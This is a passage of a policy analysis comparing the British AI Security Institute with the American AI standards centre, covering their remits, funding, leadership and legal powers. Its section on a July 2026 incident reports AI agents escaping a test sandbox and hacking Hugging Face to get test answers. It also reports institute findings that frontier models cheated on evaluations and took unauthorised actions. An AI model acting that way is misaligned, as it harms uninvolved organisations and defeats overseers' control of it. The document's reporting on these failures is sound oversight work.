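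But most of the outside work came after release, when faults are harder to correct. Only developers can give an authoritative account of details such as the sources of their training data. Reuel and colleagues also looked at the British institute's reports but excluded them because subjects such as biosecurity fell outside their study. An official who wanted to compare bias with biological weapons would have to combine two bodies of research, produced by different people using different measures.

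Evidence also has to reach the people who set priorities. In early November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre did release its draft guidance on uplift later that month. If it publishes little, people outside government may underestimate even the risks it does test.

### The case for a narrow remit

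A narrow remit lets a small body study a few dangers in depth, and a government could learn more from that than from superficial work on many. In the worked example, cutting the list from five risks to two increases the hacking team from about 10 people to 21. Doubling a team may more than double what it can do, because some tests need a minimum number of specialists. Five people might not be able to build a realistic company network for models to attack, or run a laboratory study with novices.

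A fixed list also keeps evaluators from changing direction after every alarming headline. Security findings often reach a minister who can act on them. Japan's prime minister, for example, ordered measures to protect infrastructure because of fears about a single model. It is less clear which minister would respond to evidence that chatbots give poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice, or what that minister would do.

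There is also a respectable case for demanding strong evidence. Casper and colleagues quote several people who make it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, wanted policy based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should first understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen authors, many of them academics, wanted a high standard of evidence for risks that lead to "highly committal" policies.

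These arguments are about regulation, which can impose large costs on companies and is hard to reverse. Voluntary testing costs much less and is one of the main ways to get the evidence. A government can reasonably demand strong evidence before it restricts a model, and much weaker evidence before it asks two researchers to study a possible danger. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks.

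The need for focus is therefore a better defence of a narrow remit than the demand for demonstrable risks. But a body can focus on a few dangers without excluding the rest. If the body in the example limited its list to hacking and biological weapons but kept four of its 40 evaluators for other subjects, its two teams would have 18.6 and 17.4 evaluators instead of 20.6 and 19.4. It would lose little depth and would have a way to find out if its list was wrong.

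*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the stronger objection that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will itself cause security failures, because the two interact. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but a civilian example came in July 2026, when AI agents carried out a cyber attack that nobody had ordered.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability, and had put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

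*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The known damage was limited. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets.

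The incident was a cyber attack caused by a failure of control. OpenAI (2026) described it as an "unprecedented cyber incident", but also concluded that the company needed to improve its models' alignment and its monitoring of internal tests. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called it a clear example of misalignment.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that they had done what they were asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the word fitted, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Neither suggested that the agents had developed malicious goals. The absence of such goals makes the incident more worrying in one respect, because an ordinary instruction to solve a test was enough to produce it.

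Both institutes had people measuring models' hacking ability, and OpenAI cited a British evaluation that had found GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to sustain long attacks. Testers measure this ability by telling a model to attack something, but in July the models attacked a target that nobody had given them. To anticipate that, a testing body also needed people studying whether models stay within their instructions.

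The British institute had such people. That same month it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. All five models tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the OpenAI incident, was 12.6 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

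One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because staff had set it up incorrectly. The model taking it tried to get into AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. This was a smaller version of what happened at OpenAI. AISI presented the study as being about whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, which is much closer to loss of control than to ordinary cyber security.

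Even so, the institute did not prevent agents from taking unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests. Its security team discovered the actions on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Staff had deliberately given these agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped. The institute had no system for monitoring the test live, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. A broad remit had given it staff who understood the danger, but it had not applied their findings to its own tests quickly enough. It then investigated the incident as both a cyber security problem and an alignment problem.

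The American centre had also studied cheating, about seven months before the OpenAI incident, but Hamin and Edelman focused on whether it made test scores misleading. They described models' willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as "a separate and important issue" and did not pursue it. Leaving it out was sensible for an article about measurement, but it was the issue that mattered most in July.

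The centre came closer to the problem in January with CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covered agents that pursue the wrong aims without an attacker, and the centre also sought advice on how to confine agents and monitor what they do. This describes the July incident well, but the centre was not testing whether any particular model would break out.

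Under the British remit, someone was therefore more likely to be looking for this kind of failure. The label given to the incident would also affect the response. If the body in the worked example treated it as hacking and raised the hacking score from 80 to 95, its hacking team would grow from 20.6 to 22.4 people under the two-risk remit. The extra staff might measure how well models attack when told to. Under the three-risk remit, the body could instead raise the score for loss of control and assign more people to find out why the agents ignored their limits.

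Neither remit guaranteed that government testers would see the models in time. According to OpenAI, the more capable model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so pre-release testing might never have included it. Covino and colleagues recommended extending the American government's voluntary testing framework to models that companies use internally.

The White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Members of a Senate subcommittee later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. In Britain, Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask how the incident affected the country's approach to AI safety, and how confident the government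 was that developers were testing their models properly before release (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

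## Money, leadership and legal power behind the new priorities

The two governments gave their testing bodies similar priorities in 2025 but very different means of acting on them. By November 2026 the British institute had about eight times the American centre's yearly budget, and ministers had promised it more money. The American centre had lost two directors since April, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither body had a legal right to test a model before its release.

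### A $10 million centre

Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the British institute receives about $80 million a year.

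The centre has to carry out all six functions of its 2025 remit with this money. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and equipment, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for the computing power needed to test AI agents. Lack of money may be one reason the centre has published so little on biology and chemistry, though secrecy is at least as likely.

By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may value the testing, but a well-funded centre that runs voluntary tests would also suit it better than a regulator that could delay its products.

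### Two directors gone by July

The centre hired Collin Burns as its director in April 2026. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started over his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and The Hill reported that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director, and he still held both jobs in November.

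The reported objection was to ties with Anthropic in particular, at a time when the administration was quarrelling with the company. Ties to any AI company can be a good reason to keep someone out of this post, since the director oversees tests of that company's models and its rivals'. But if ties to an out-of-favour company can disqualify a candidate, the centre will find it harder to recruit, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with the firms that build them.

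The centre also seemed to have little standing in Washington that summer. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, noted that the White House did not name the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle when it announced the clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The centre would have been an obvious partner, because hacking was the danger it had measured most often. David Sacks, the White House adviser who might have argued for including it, had stepped down in March, and Trump had not replaced him by the time Fall left.

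### What the centre stopped publishing

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems were performing. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

The centre published guidance on AI incidents in October and its draft on measuring uplift in late November. But it released few test results, and had published no full evaluation of an American model since 2024.

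The centre wrote the October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It concerns "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Such incidents are close to loss of control, which Lutnick's department had left out of the June 2025 remit. The agencies recommend ten practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting that activity down, and checking that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.

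Another of the ten practices is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, so the centre cannot make a company report that its agents have broken out of a test, and it may find out only if the company chooses to tell it.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the informal request to report to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

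Critics told the news agency that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They also worried that officials might change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in this area. Others argued that working more closely with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

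There is some evidence for both views. The centre's absence from Gold Eagle suggests that it needed more prominence, and the removal of Burns suggests that the White House was willing to let a political quarrel affect the centre's work.

Closeness to the head of government can be acceptable. The British institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, which the government announced, and its directors wrote directly to the prime minister that November in a letter the institute published. An informal arrangement, by contrast, leaves no public record of who saw a draft finding or asked for changes. Even if the White House had not influenced the results, it could not easily show that.

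### The third name

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In the order, Trump told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October the centre was calling itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

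Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. Trump uses the term for all AI, so the new name does not mean that the centre has begun to study such systems. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists the same six functions that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This renaming did not come with a new remit, unlike the one in 2025.

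The voluntary safety accord probably matters more. Under it, Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would check compliance. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The centre would be a natural choice to monitor the accord because it already has testing agreements with several developers, but it would struggle to add that to its other duties on a budget of $10 million a year.

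Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry. He also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his council of science and technology advisers. The centre, which had no full-time director, was now one of several bodies advising the president on AI and the only one with a full-time technical staff.

### How the American government gets to see new models

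The centre depends on companies' consent to test unreleased models. Its first agreements, in 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. By early June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

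On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a sharp change of policy. In January 2025 Trump had told agencies to remove obstacles to American dominance in AI.

Like the centre's published tests, the order gave priority to hacking. National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of it, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained. The order also dealt with AI in cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

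Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Customers regained access on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the national security law publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

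The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and its tests may have informed the decision, but it had no authority under its remit to make that decision. Developers give the centre access voluntarily, but after this episode, a company thinking of refusing has to consider that another part of the same department can take its models off the market.

The centre's part in the 30-day reviews is also unclear, because the White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the cyber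 director's office, which suggests that the White House runs the framework itself, although the centre may do some of the testing. Without the documents, outsiders cannot tell which agency decides whether a model passes, or whether anyone tests it for dangers other than hacking.

### The House bill

A law could give the centre a more secure future than executive orders and departmental announcements have. On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a name closer to the British institute's.

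The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress could later provide less. Even the full amount would give the centre only about a quarter of the British institute's current annual budget. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have put the centre ahead of its British counterpart. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

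After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In late November the centre was still using the name the administration had given it that autumn, which suggests that the bill had not become law. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger draft bill that would establish the centre in law, set rules on frontier model safety and limit many state AI laws. Including the centre in the larger bill could give it a place in a major law, but would tie a proposal with unanimous committee support to a much more contentious one.

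If the bill passed, a president could no longer close the centre simply by revoking an order or reorganising a department. The bill would not settle the dispute over the centre's independence, because the centre would still be part of the executive branch, and it would not necessarily restore the subjects that Lutnick dropped. On the same day, though, the committee approved a separate bill that would require NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content, a subject that was part of the centre's work on synthetic content under Biden.

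### Britain's October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the British institute in a set of AI measures for his Budget. According to the Associated Press, that is more than the institute's annual budget. It is also more than the $120 million that Obernolte's bill would authorise for the American centre over six years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, conducting research and developing technical standards.

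Money particularly helps a body that competes with AI companies for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. They also report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models.

Healey announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab at the same time, with £100 million of public money. The institute tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, whereas the lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab is part of a £165 million initiative. The other £65 million is for monitoring for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

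The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as having up to £300 million behind it. Up to £200 million of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as credits and access to their models, not as cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The lab can use credits to run large models, but not to pay biologists or buy equipment, and the value of the credits depends on prices the companies set. The government also now relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for help with biosecurity while the institute tests their models for biological dangers.

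The package also included £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The security measures, including the biosecurity initiative and the institute's extra funding, came to £415 million. Less than a third of that was for the institute, and most was for defending the country against attacks and outbreaks rather than testing AI models.

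Beyond security, Healey promised a smaller sum, £10 million a year, for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. That is more than the American centre's entire budget.

### Should the British institute have legal powers?

The institute has relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models since it opened, and that access has never been entirely secure. In 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not given the institute access to unreleased models, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park, Computer Weekly reported. In September 2026 the institute lost access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold back new models. The companies had no legal duty in Britain to provide access despite that request.

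Labour's promised law to put the institute on a statutory footing might still have let companies refuse to share their models. The government told the science committee that a statute would strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the UK institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. By October 2026, calls for regulation were growing louder, and Taylor (2026) described the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as being on a "delicate path".

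In November the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the present voluntary arrangement does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of powers to demand access, require incident reports or halt a model's deployment. The committee was also concerned about "irreversible release", because a developer cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

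The committee's point about disagreements is the strongest argument for new powers. Better relations with companies might solve the access problem, and more money might improve the tests, but neither would help if the institute found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway.

Companies currently help the institute's staff find weaknesses in their models, and they might be less open if the same staff could fine them or stop a release. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by giving those powers to a separate regulator and leaving testing to the institute. That would also fit the committee's view that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable, using evidence from researchers.

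Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's legal reach. Britain could require tests as a condition of sale in Britain, but a developer might then launch later there or not at all. Such a rule would also do little about open-weight models published abroad, which anyone in Britain could download. The committee therefore also recommended international cooperation, and asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

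### Acting on a bad result

The two bodies have different budgets despite their shared focus on security. Political support probably affects funding more than that focus does. British ministers of both main parties had backed the institute since 2023, whereas the American centre had been created under the previous president and spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

The American government, however, has more power to act than the British government. Suppose both bodies tested an unreleased American model and found that it could break into company networks on its own, but the developer still wanted to release it. The British institute could warn the company and the prime minister and publish its findings, but the British government would have no power designed to stop the release. The American centre could also only advise, but the Commerce Department might use export controls,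 as it did against Anthropic, and would not have to publish the tests behind its decision.
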